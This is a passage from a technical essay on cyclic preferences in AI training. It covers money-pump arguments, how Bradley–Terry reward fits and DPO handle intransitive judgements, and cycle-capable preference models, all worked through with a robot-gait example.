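Methods for cleaning the data tend to treat all three as errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a way to remove cycles from model judges' preferences. It assumes that the cycles come mainly from random mistakes around a true ranking, but acknowledges that judges who weigh accuracy against creativity, for example, may have genuinely intransitive preferences. When a comparison in a cycle contradicts a reward model trained on human-verified data, *Skywork-Reward-V2* corrects it or gives it less weight. Because that model gives each response a single score, it contradicts at least one comparison in every cycle, whether the cycle came from a mistake or from a real conflict between features.

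## Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

A judge who applies the majority-of-features rule without error can still have cyclic preferences. Methods that remove cycles from preference data treat them as mistakes, but showing that this judge is doing something wrong requires an argument. The best-known argument is the money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose the owner of a walking robot compares gaits by the majority rule and so prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The robot currently uses gait A. A dealer offers to replace A with B for a dollar, then B with C for another dollar, then C with A for a third, and the owner accepts each offer. The robot is now back to gait A, the owner is three dollars poorer, and the dealer can make the same offers again.

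Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it with a dean who offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences among them form a cycle, and the dean collects $20 for each swap.

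The robot's owner loses money only if four things are true:

- The owner accepts a swap whenever the new gait is preferable to the current one.
- A small enough fee never reverses a preference.
- Earlier swaps do not change the owner's preferences.
- The owner does not think ahead to later offers.

Gustafsson argues that whether people are rational cannot depend on the situations they happen to face, and he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dealer. He counts a set of preferences as irrational in every situation if it would force someone in some possible situation to pay for what was available for free.

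### Whether a small fee can reverse a preference

In Gustafsson's view, anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to get it. This is not obvious for someone who follows the majority rule, which ignores the sizes of differences. If the owner counts money as a fourth feature with the same weight as the others, B beats A on speed and stability but loses on height and price, so the two tie and the owner has no reason to pay even a cent for B. If money has less than a quarter of the total weight and the other features share the rest equally, the owner will pay any price for B, because the rule treats a fee of a million dollars the same as a fee of one dollar.

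Even if money counts as an equal feature, the dealer can still exploit the owner by taking payment in the quality of the gait. A⁻, a slightly worse copy of A, still beats C on height and speed. The dealer can therefore swap A for B, B for C and C for A⁻ without charging money, and leave the robot with a gait that A dominates. The pumps below use A⁻ as the payment. The owner prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to C, C to B, and B to both A and A⁻.

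Under the dominant-feature rule, A and A⁻ tie because both are labelled "high", so the owner would not regard having A⁻ instead of A as a loss. Gustafsson accepts that it is not irrational to give up something one does not care about. To pump this owner, the dealer would have to charge something else, such as money that the owner uses to break ties.

### Looking ahead

An owner who knows all three offers in advance can work backwards from the last. At the third offer, the owner would swap C for A⁻. Accepting C at the second offer therefore leads to A⁻, and the owner would rather keep B. So the owner accepts only the first offer and ends up with B, which the owner prefers to A. If only the dealer knows what is coming, the owner may still lose, but Gustafsson concedes that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

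Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a more persistent dealer, who repeats any offer that the owner refuses, up to a total of three offers. In the last round, the owner accepts whatever the dealer offers. Working backwards, the owner finds that refusing the first offer would lead to C and accepting it would lead to A⁻. The owner prefers A⁻ to C, and so makes all three swaps and ends up with A⁻, despite having foreseen this outcome.

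This pump depends on predicting what the owner would do after refusing the first offer. But if it is irrational to refuse, an owner who has refused has just acted irrationally, and might do so again. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by rearranging the offers so that accepting any of them ends the dealing. The owner again starts with A:

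| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A⁻ | second offer, which leads to C | accept A⁻ |
| Second | C | third offer, which leads to B | accept C |
| Third | B | keeps A | accept B |

The first offer makes the robot's gait slightly worse and changes nothing else, and the owner accepts it. The owner would also turn down the second offer if it stood alone, because the owner prefers A to C. But refusing it leads to B, and the owner prefers C to B.

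Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that owners who have made no irrational choice so far remain rational and trust themselves to do so. They never have to predict what someone would do after acting irrationally. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. The owner would still be rational at the third and would take B. Foreseeing this, the owner should have taken C at the second offer, so refusing it was irrational after all. Suppose instead it were rational to refuse just the first offer. The owner would then take C at the second. But A⁻ beats C, so refusing the first offer was irrational too.

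They also describe a version with about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. If one cent never reverses a preference between neighbouring options in the cycle, the owner accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars to keep A.

### Remembering and sticking to a plan

The owner could escape the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson rules this out with what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the person can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people and machines can remember what they have already turned down.

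The descriptions of the options could include what the owner remembers of past offers. An owner might like A⁻ in general but dislike "A⁻ when I could have kept A for free". Gustafsson replies that if people may redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices can count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person need not be indifferent between them. By the third offer of the original pump, the chance to keep A for free is gone, so he thinks the owner should ignore it as a sunk cost.

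The reply is less convincing for the rearranged pump, where the owner still has A when the first offer arrives. Gustafsson says the owner can foresee losing A anyway, and should treat it as a cost that will be sunk. But the owner loses A only by acting on the cyclic preferences later, and an owner with a plan intends not to do that.

The owner might instead adopt new preferences when the trading begins. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because the owner had to give up the cyclic preferences to avoid paying.

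A third possibility is to keep the preferences but not always act on them. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, defends a version of this that borrows a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option covers another if it is preferable to that option and to everything that option beats. A covers A⁻ because it beats both A⁻ and C, the only option A⁻ beats. Nothing covers A, B or C. If the owner must never end a series of choices with a covered option, A⁻ is ruled out and the other three gaits are allowed. To follow this rule, the owner has to refuse the dealer's first offer and at some point choose against a pairwise preference.

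Gustafsson considers it irrational in itself to choose one option while preferring another that is available, since a person's preference at the moment of choice should already include everything the person cares about. Thoma answers that someone with cyclic preferences who has to choose among gaits A, B and C all at once must also choose one while preferring another. This is a good answer when all three gaits are available, but it is harder to accept at the dealer's third offer, when only A and B remain, the owner prefers B, and nothing else depends on the choice.

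The rearranged money pump shows that an agent who acts on every pairwise preference will sometimes accept a loss and get nothing in return, even with perfect foresight. Gustafsson blames the preferences for this, but Thoma shows that one could equally blame acting on all of them.

### Arguments that cycles can be reasonable

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that cyclic preferences can be reasonable when someone judges options on two or more features and their response to differences in at least one feature is not proportional to the size of those differences.

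In Baumann's example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes each dish better than the cheaper one. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 matters. Baumann supposes that each step up gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, a net gain of 0.199. Fred therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. He resembles Tversky's car buyer, who adds one cheap extra after another, except that Fred notices every $2 and gives it a small weight.

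Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, gives a case with three features, which comes from a 2018 working paper by Thoma:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| Second | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Third | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers the second to the first for its size and view, the third to the second for its size and commute, and the first to the third for its view and commute. As with the gaits, the preferred option is better on two of the three features each time. Each preference sounds sensible when described this way, and Edward lists the case among those in which cyclic preferences seem rational.

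According to Baumann, the philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that which features matter, or how much they matter, may change from one pair of options to the next. Baumann avoids this assumption because critics could object that anyone can produce a cycle by changing the rules between comparisons.

Baumann also answers the money pump argument. He says a rational person would stop trading on realising what was going on. He adds that the argument begs the question, because it presupposes that people can always avoid intransitive preferences. If Fred's tastes make them unavoidable, he is at worst irrational through no fault of his own. Baumann thinks a person should simply pick an option when none is best.

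Baumann accepts that cyclic preferences have a drawback. Suppose that someone prefers gait B to A, C to B, and A to C, and that two robots choose their gaits by the same roll of a die. On a 1 or 2, the first robot uses A and the second uses B. On a 3 or 4, they use B and C, and on a 5 or 6, C and A. The second robot has the preferred gait on every roll, yet both robots use each gait a third of the time. Someone with cyclic preferences therefore has to give up either dominance, the principle that an option that is better in every case is better overall, or the principle that only the chances of each gait matter. Baumann expects that a modified principle of dominance will be enough.

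### What could justify the cycle of gaits

Unlike Fred as Baumann describes him, the robot's owner could have avoided the cycle with a weighted sum. With equal weights, the gaits tie and the owner can use any of them. It is therefore unclear what reason there is to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

Each of the three swaps looks like an improvement, but together they change nothing because the gains and losses on every feature cancel out. Defending the cycle requires saying that the importance of a large difference is not the sum of the importance of the smaller differences that make it up.

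Baumann is willing to say this because he thinks people can value an option only by comparing it with another. But comparisons do not have to produce cycles, since margins that add up still give a reward function. Baumann needs a reason to respond to differences disproportionately. Fred at least has an attitude to money that many people would recognise. It is less clear why two gains of 0.4 should outweigh one loss of 0.8 on a scale where the owner regards each 0.1 as equally valuable.

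Changing which features count from pair to pair does not help much either. The owner might say that stability counts in favour of B over A because A is close to falling over. But C is the most stable gait, so stability should count even more in favour of C over A, and the owner prefers A to C.

The owner has a better reason for cyclic preferences if they don't know the right weights. Suppose every combination of weights for height, speed and stability is equally likely to be right. B has a higher weighted sum than A whenever height's weight is below one third, which has a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. By the same calculation, C is more likely than not to be better than B, and A is more likely than not to be better than C. An owner who picks the gait that is more likely to be better will therefore cycle. Gustafsson mentions a similar case with specially numbered dice, where preferring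 whichever die is more likely to win leads to a cycle.

B is more likely to be better than A, but the two are equally good on average. B can be ahead by at most 0.4 and behind by as much as 0.8, and the difference averages to zero over all the possible weights. An owner who has to use just one gait should therefore be indifferent between them. But someone who only has to say which of two gaits is better, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should give the cyclic answers. A rater who compares video clips has roughly this task, and so can have a good reason to give cyclic answers without valuing the gaits in a cyclic way.

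Thoma suggests that a cycle might also go wrong because people usually start with attitudes to single features and form preferences between whole options only near the end of their deliberation, so those preferences can misrepresent what they care about. If the owner cares only that the robot walks higher, faster and more steadily, those attitudes rank A above A⁻ but do not rank A, B and C against one another. Ending up with A⁻ is then clearly a mistake, and strict preferences among A, B and C go beyond what the owner's attitudes support.

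### Two senses of "exploitable"

An agent or policy is exploitable in one sense if a series of trades makes it poorer, and in another if a judge prefers some other policy to it. Neither kind of exploitability implies the other.

A robot that always uses gait A and accepts no offers never loses anything through trade. But a judge who applies the majority rule with equal weights prefers gait B to gait A by a margin of one third.

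Now suppose that the robot picks one of the three gaits at random for each run, with equal chances. Against this lottery, any single gait wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and ties with itself a third of the time, so its average margin is zero. The lottery is therefore the minimax winner for the three gaits, which means that the judge doesn't prefer any other gait or lottery to it on average, so no preferred policy can replace it.

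The robot's owner may still lose money, because the lottery is unbeaten only before the draw. Whichever gait is drawn, another gait beats it. After the draw, a dealer can offer the owner that better gait for two cents. An owner who acts on pairwise preferences swaps A for B, B for C or C for A, and so always pays. Each gait still has a one-third chance of being the final one, so the owner has spent two cents on an identical lottery. An owner who foresees this would even pay one cent beforehand to make the dealer go away. Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind against agents who try to protect themselves by avoiding any option they would not have chosen from the full set of plans.

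An owner who accepts the result of the draw pays nothing, but doing so requires a kind of commitment that Gustafsson calls irrational and Thoma allows. The minimax property does not provide this commitment, because it concerns how a judge compares whole policies, not how someone responds to a series of offers, as in the money pump.

### The judge and the trained agent

So far the owner has both judged the gaits and acted on the judgements. In reinforcement learning these roles are usually separate. A judge compares behaviours, and a training algorithm uses the judgements to produce a policy. A policy that moves a robot's legs may have no way to trade one gait for another, in which case nobody can money-pump it, however cyclic the judge's preferences are.

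The agent may not have cyclic preferences even if the judge does. If a developer fits a scalar reward to the judge's verdicts and trains an agent to maximise it, the agent ranks all behaviours by a single number. As long as the reward also counts payments, no series of swaps can lead the agent to pay to end up with what it already had. The judge may still prefer another behaviour to the one the agent learned.

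An agent can also adopt the judge's cyclic preferences. Suppose a robot applies the majority rule while walking and changes gait whenever another gait beats its current one. It will go from A to B to C and back to A, losing energy at each change even though no dealer is involved.

The developer may be easier to exploit as a money pump than the robot. Suppose that a developer retrains the robot whenever the judge prefers a new gait to the current one, and pays for the computing time. After three rounds, the robot is back to gait A, although the judge approved every change. The developer can miss this cycle by comparing each new version only with its predecessor. If the developer keeps the older versions and has the judge compare C with A as well as with B, the cycle can be detected before the third round of training.

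## What happens when one reward function is fitted to cyclic preferences

A developer who trains an agent on comparisons seldom checks them for cycles, and the usual fitting procedure does not reveal any. It returns a reward function even when none matches the judge's preferences. If those preferences are cyclic, the option with the highest reward depends on how strong each preference is and on which pairs the developer compared.

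### The Bradley–Terry model

The procedure starts with a set of comparisons, to which the developer fits a scalar reward r, normally with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that the judge prefers x to y is

P(x, y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The difference in reward between x and y is the log-odds of the preference, log(P(x, y) / P(y, x)), where P(x, y) is the probability that x is preferred to y. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1.1 in favor of x gives 75%.

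The best-fitting rewards are those that make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible. Finding them means minimising the loss

Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss if the winner has a much higher reward than the loser, and a lot if it has a much lower one.

The developer then trains a policy to maximise the average reward. With language models, developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the model before this stage of training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the best policy under this penalty produces each option with a probability proportional to

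(probability under the reference policy) × e^(βr)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Fitted rewards for the three gaits

Suppose a judge picks one feature at random for each comparison and prefers the gait that scores higher on it. The judge picks height 40% of the time, speed 35% and stability 25%. B is faster and more stable than A, so the judge prefers B to A 60% of the time. Likewise, the judge prefers C to B 65% of the time and A to C 75% of the time. The margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same as under the majority rule with these weights.

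With many comparisons, equally divided among the three pairs, the fit is:

| Gait | Share of its comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 0.20 |
| B | 47.5% | −0.07 |
| C | 45% | −0.13 |

Only differences in reward matter, so the rewards here are set to sum to zero. An agent that maximises this reward always uses gait A, even though the judge prefers B to A.

A penalty softens the result but does not change the ranking of the gaits. If the reference policy uses the three gaits equally often and β is 1, the agent uses A 40% of the time, B 31% and C 29%. If β is 10, it uses A 91% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that a large β can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour.

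A comes out on top because of a property of the loss. At the minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each gait equals its actual number of wins. For A, this means

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.4 + 0.75

A higher reward always brings more predicted wins, so the gaits with more wins get higher rewards. A gets the highest reward because it loses narrowly to B but beats C comfortably, which gives it the most wins overall. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that the fitted rewards rank options by their chance of beating a random draw from the distribution of options, which is a version of the Borda count. This holds if both options in each comparison are drawn independently from that distribution and each option can have any reward.

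As a description of the judge, the fit is poor:

| Preference | Judge | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 57% |
| B over C | 35% | 52% |
| A over C | 75% | 58% |

The model gets the direction of two preferences wrong. Always predicting that the gait with the higher reward wins would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the order A, C, B would be right 60% of the time, because that order contradicts only the weakest of the three preferences. Predictions that followed the cycle would be right 67% of the time. Low accuracy does not prove that there is a cycle, because a judge who answers almost at random would also cause low accuracy.

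According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also keep only the majority answer for each pair before fitting. Each gait would then have one win and one loss, so all three rewards would be equal and would no longer favour A.

### Dependence on the pairs compared

Now suppose the developer never compares A with C. A reward function can fit the other two preferences exactly, with B 0.41 above A and C 0.62 above B. C then has the highest reward, and the model predicts that the judge would prefer C to A 74% of the time, when the judge actually prefers A to C 75% of the time. The developer can't detect this error from the data, because the only comparison that could reveal it is missing.

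Leaving out a different pair gives a different winner:

| Pair left out | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0.41 | 1.02 | C |
| A and B | 1.72 | 0 | 0.62 | A |
| B and C | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0 | B |

Each time, the winner is the gait whose only defeat is missing from the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same observation about three groups of annotators whose pooled preferences form a cycle, and uses it to argue for a different kind of solution, in which one policy responds to another.

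C gets the highest reward whenever the developer compares A with C less than half as often as each of the other pairs, not only when the developer never compares them. If the developer compares them exactly half as often, A and C get the same reward.

The comparisons often come from the agent's own behaviour, so how often the agent uses each behaviour affects the fitted reward. Suppose the robot uses gait A in 80% of its runs and B and C in 10% each, and the developer compares randomly chosen runs. If a comparison between two runs of the same gait counts as half a win, A beats a random run 51.5% of the time, B 56.5% and C 31.5%, so B gets the highest reward. If the robot mostly used B, C would get the highest reward, and if it mostly used C, A would. A developer who keeps collecting new runs, refitting the reward and retraining the robot could therefore move it from A to B to C and back to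 A indefinitely.

### The part of the preferences that a reward can express

How much of a set of preferences a reward can capture is measurable. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method that splits pairwise margins into a part that comes from scores and a part that is purely cyclic. When every pair has been compared equally often, the score s(x) is the average margin of x against all the options, including a margin of 0 against itself. Each margin is then

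M(x, y) = s(x) − s(y) + cyclic part

For the gaits, the scores are 0.1 for A, −0.033 for B and −0.067 for C:

| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| C over B | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

These scores minimize the sum of the squared remainders. The squares of the three margins sum to 0.38 and those of the cyclic parts to 0.33, so the cyclic part accounts for about 88% of the total. A reward function can represent only the other 12%. The scores are almost exactly half the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards, because log-odds are about twice the margin when a preference is close to 50%.

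The cyclic part is the same for any feature weights, because the margins around this cycle always add up to 1 and each pair gets one third. Changing the weights changes only the scores. With equal weights, all the scores are zero and the preferences are entirely cyclic. Preferences can also have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. With a weight of 0.6 on height and 0.2 on each of the other features, the preferences are transitive, but the cyclic part still accounts for 44% of the sum of the squared margins.

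If some pairs have never been compared, the method produces a third part, called harmonic. Suppose four gaits form a cycle and the developer compares only neighbours in it. No three gaits have all been compared with one another, so the inconsistency appears only around the whole cycle. The harmonic part captures this kind of inconsistency, and the locally cyclic part captures inconsistencies within sets of three.

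### Cyclic parts without cyclic preferences

The Bradley–Terry model uses log-odds instead of margins. By the matching test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a reward reproduces the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. For the gaits, the sum is 0.41 + 0.62 + 1.10 = 2.12, or 0.71 per pair.

This number also predicts how badly the model will fit. When preferences are near 50%, the unavoidable extra loss per comparison is about one eighth of the square of the cyclic part. Here that gives an estimate of 0.063, and the actual loss is 0.058. Xing applied a one-eighth rule to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and it predicted the misfit to within about ten percent. The cyclic part of the votes was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single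 score per language model can account for them.

The votes do not show that anyone's preferences are cyclic, because Xing's own explanation does not require it. In Xing's model, the person has a true reward, but the log-odds of each answer are

(default tendency) + (attention) × (difference in true reward)

The default tendency covers influences such as the order or format of the options. Attention is higher for differences that are easy to notice, such as a broken sentence, than for subtle factual errors. If attention is the same for every pair, the fitted reward is the true reward on another scale. If attention varies, the log-odds are no longer additive across pairs, but the better option in each pair is still more likely to be chosen as long as there is no default tendency.

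The fitted reward can then rank the options wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair, as Xing shows with a three-option example. The same can happen with the gaits, even if the judge is always attentive. Suppose the judge judges by height 51% of the time, by stability 45% and by speed 4%. The judge then prefers A to B 51% of the time, A to C 55%, and C to B 96%. These preferences are transitive and A beats both other gaits, but C wins the most comparisons overall and gets the highest reward.

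C is a defensible choice here, since it almost ties with A and does far better against B than A does. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with narrow majorities. But a developer who treats the reward as an estimate of the judge's preferences would not expect it to rank C above a gait that beats every other.

### A proof that the procedure can miss the minimax winner

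Adding randomness to the policy does not solve the problem in general. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some preferences and some reference policy, the usual procedure does not produce the minimax winner. It proves the same for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO treats the logarithm of (new probability / reference probability) as an option's reward, up to a scale factor.

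Their example has three options, a, b and c. The judge prefers a to b 70% of the time, always prefers b to c, and always prefers c to a. The minimax winner is a lottery that assigns probability 5/12 to a, 5/12 to b and 1/6 to c. Every option has an average margin of zero against this lottery. For example, option a has a margin of 0.4 against b and −1 against c, so its average margin is 5/12 × 0.4 − 1/6 × 1 = 0.

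The proof assumes that the usual procedure fits a reward of 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. If the reference policy is uniform, the trained policy then chooses a and c equally often, whatever the strength of the penalty. The minimax winner chooses a two and a half times as often as c, so the trained policy cannot be the minimax winner.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives slightly different rewards: −0.42 for a, 0.42 for b and 0 for c. These rewards strengthen the conclusion, because a policy trained on them chooses a less often than c.

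Under DPO, a policy that matches the minimax winner gives a and b the same implicit reward and c a lower one. The lower reward for c improves the prediction that b beats c less than it worsens the prediction that c beats a. The uniform reference policy therefore has a lower loss, so the minimax winner cannot be the policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

The theorem shows only that the failure can happen. If all three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, the fitted rewards are equal, and a penalised policy with a uniform reference stays uniform, which makes it the minimax winner. But with a finite number of comparisons, one option will usually get a slightly higher reward by chance, and an agent trained without a penalty will then choose it every time. When Swamy and colleagues tested their own algorithm, SPO, the policies trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing a single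 option. They also suggest that refitting the reward often enough on the agent's latest behaviour may bring the average of its policies close to the minimax winner, even if each policy just switches to the option that beats the previous policy's choice.

### Richer representations

In these examples, each option has its own separate reward. A reward model for text instead turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and computes the reward from the embedding. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

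Dong and colleagues show that the embedding affects which cycles remain in the preferences the reward model is fitted to. The model's extra loss, compared with predicting from the true probabilities, is exactly the sum of two terms. The first is the information lost by merging responses that people treat differently. The second is the loss from fitting a single reward to the preferences that remain visible after merging. A richer embedding reduces the first term but tends to increase the second, because it separates responses whose preferences form cycles.

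In the example of the weighted judge of gaits, an embedding that records only whether a gait's height score is above 0.7 merges B and C. This leaves two groups, so there can be no cycle.

| Embedding | Loss from merging | Loss from forcing one reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaits look alike | 0.0655 | 0 | 0.0655 |
| A is distinct, B and C look alike | 0.0580 | 0 | 0.0580 |
| All gaits are distinct | 0 | 0.0577 | 0.0577 |

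Separating B from C moves nearly all the loss from one column to the other and hardly changes the total. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction the simpler one made, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise, because the reward function does not have to depend on the new information.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. As the embeddings grew, the first term fell and the second rose. They also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. By the argument above, cycles alone cannot make the total rise again if the embeddings are nested and each reward is the best possible one. The rise would need another cause, such as imperfect fitting. The results are therefore better evidence that richer embeddings expose cycles than that developers should keep embeddings small.

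They also prove a lower bound on the extra loss, for rewards that do not imply preferences more extreme than those the model sees:

extra loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × q, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ))

Here e is the average squared error in the probabilities caused by merging, and q is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every preference has a probability of at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided preference. The bound can be far below the true loss. When the three gaits are all distinct and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.003 and the true loss is 0.038. This loss is lower than the one in the table because random draws sometimes pick the same gait twice.

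Training the embedding and the reward together may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues prove that neither the merging error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next as the policy changes. In their model of joint training, the process can settle only when every response that still occurs has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks those responses.

### Models that can store a cycle

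A developer can also stop giving each response a single score. The most direct alternative is a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one the judge will prefer. Such a network can learn any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, and each prediction may depend on which response comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which reads each response only once. It represents each response by a vector and computes a score for each pair. In two dimensions, where x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂), the score is

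S(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

and the chance that the judge prefers x to y is σ(S(x, y)). Swapping x and y changes the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to one.

The model rotates x by a quarter turn counter-clockwise and measures how far y points in the new direction. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from x to y, so it is positive whenever y lies less than half a turn counter-clockwise from x. If C points at 0 degrees, B at 120 and A at 240, then C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C. With vectors of length 1, each score is 0.87, which gives each of these wins a probability of 70%.

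Vectors of different lengths can store unequal preferences. The following ones reproduce the weighted judge's 60%, 65% and 75% almost exactly:

| Gait | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.24 | −1.10 |
| B | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

For example, S(A, C) = (−0.24 × 0) − (−1.10 × 1) = 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 75%.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second coordinate is 1 for every response and the first is the response's reward. The score is then x₁ − y₁, the difference in reward. All the vectors end on a line that does not pass through the origin, so their directions span less than half a turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

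With more dimensions, the model computes such a score for each pair of coordinates and adds them up. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n coordinates are enough to store any pattern of preferences among n responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematical idea to a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory that allows cycles.

Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on a dataset of cyclic preferences, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The Bradley–Terry result is expected, because every response in a balanced cycle wins as often as it loses, so the model gives them all the same reward.

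### Separating the ranking from the cycle

In two dimensions, the General Preference Model cannot represent a cycle together with an option that beats everything in it. The vectors in a cycle surround the origin, but an option beats only those whose vectors lie within half a turn on one side of its own. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that four dimensions are enough for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which the model fails.

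Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the rotation score:

S(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + (rotation score of x and y)

In this design, an option with a high enough reward beats every option in the cycle, however complicated the cycle is. Like the Hodge decomposition, the design has one term for a ranking and one for preferences a ranking cannot express.

Huang and colleagues tested models on artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, which has ratings on several criteria for four responses to each prompt. Three of the responses formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was dominant, and then to 100% as they learned the cycle. It plateaued at about 75% because three of the six pairs involve the dominant response, and guessing on the other three gets half of them right. A scalar reward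 could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

The hybrid model learned the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional version did not learn the cycle. Huang and colleagues point out that their model is a General Preference Model with a constrained embedding, so its advantage over larger versions comes mostly from having a ranking built in.

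The gains on ordinary preference data were much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained the models on a standard set of preferences and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four responses:

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

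The improvements over the better of the other two models are 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points. Removing single components of the hybrid model changed its average by similar amounts, from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58. Picking the best of four does not test whether a model has learned a cycle, so these scores are weak evidence of how many cycles the training data contained.

The two terms also did not fully separate the ranking from the cycles. The rotation score is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), far from zero for vectors of length 1. A response's average rotation score against all the others then acts as a second, hidden reward, because it depends only on that response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may have captured part of the ranking. To measure how cyclic the preferences were,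 one would have to decompose the model's total scores rather than rely on its two terms.

A model that represents the cycle accurately still doesn't give the agent an objective. With a scalar reward, the agent can choose the gait with the highest reward, even if that choice is arbitrary. The rotation score rates a gait only against a particular opponent, so the agent has nothing to maximise until the developer decides which opponents to include.

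## What counts as the best behaviour when preferences cycle

If a judge's preferences match a scalar reward, the best gait is the one with the highest reward, and no other gait beats it. When preferences cycle, there may be no such gait. Several other definitions of "best" need only the margins between pairs, but they can give different answers for the same judge. The examples below use the judge who gives height a weight of 0.4, speed 0.35 and stability 0.25, with these margins:

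M(B, A) = 0.2, M(C, B) = 0.3, M(A, C) = 0.5

### Counting wins and averaging margins

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. The three gaits have none, since each of them loses to another.

A Copeland winner is an option that wins the most pairwise comparisons. Each gait wins once, so all three tie.

A Borda winner is an option with the highest average margin. Here that is A, which also gets the highest fitted Bradley–Terry reward, although the judge prefers B to A. (The names vary. Swamy and colleagues use "Copeland winner" for the option with the highest total margin, which other writers call the Borda winner.)

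### Treating the cycle as a tie

Engineers who optimise a design for many objectives have a related problem. One design rarely Pareto-dominates another, so dominance leaves most pairs undecided. Drechsler, Drechsler and Becker (2001), in *Multi-objective Optimisation Based on Relation Favour*, proposed "favouring" whichever design is better on more objectives, which is majority rule with equal weights.

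*Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) explains how the method deals with cycles. The method draws an arrow from each option to every option it beats, merges the options on a cycle into one class, and ranks the classes. Gaits A, B and C are in one class, so the method returns all three.

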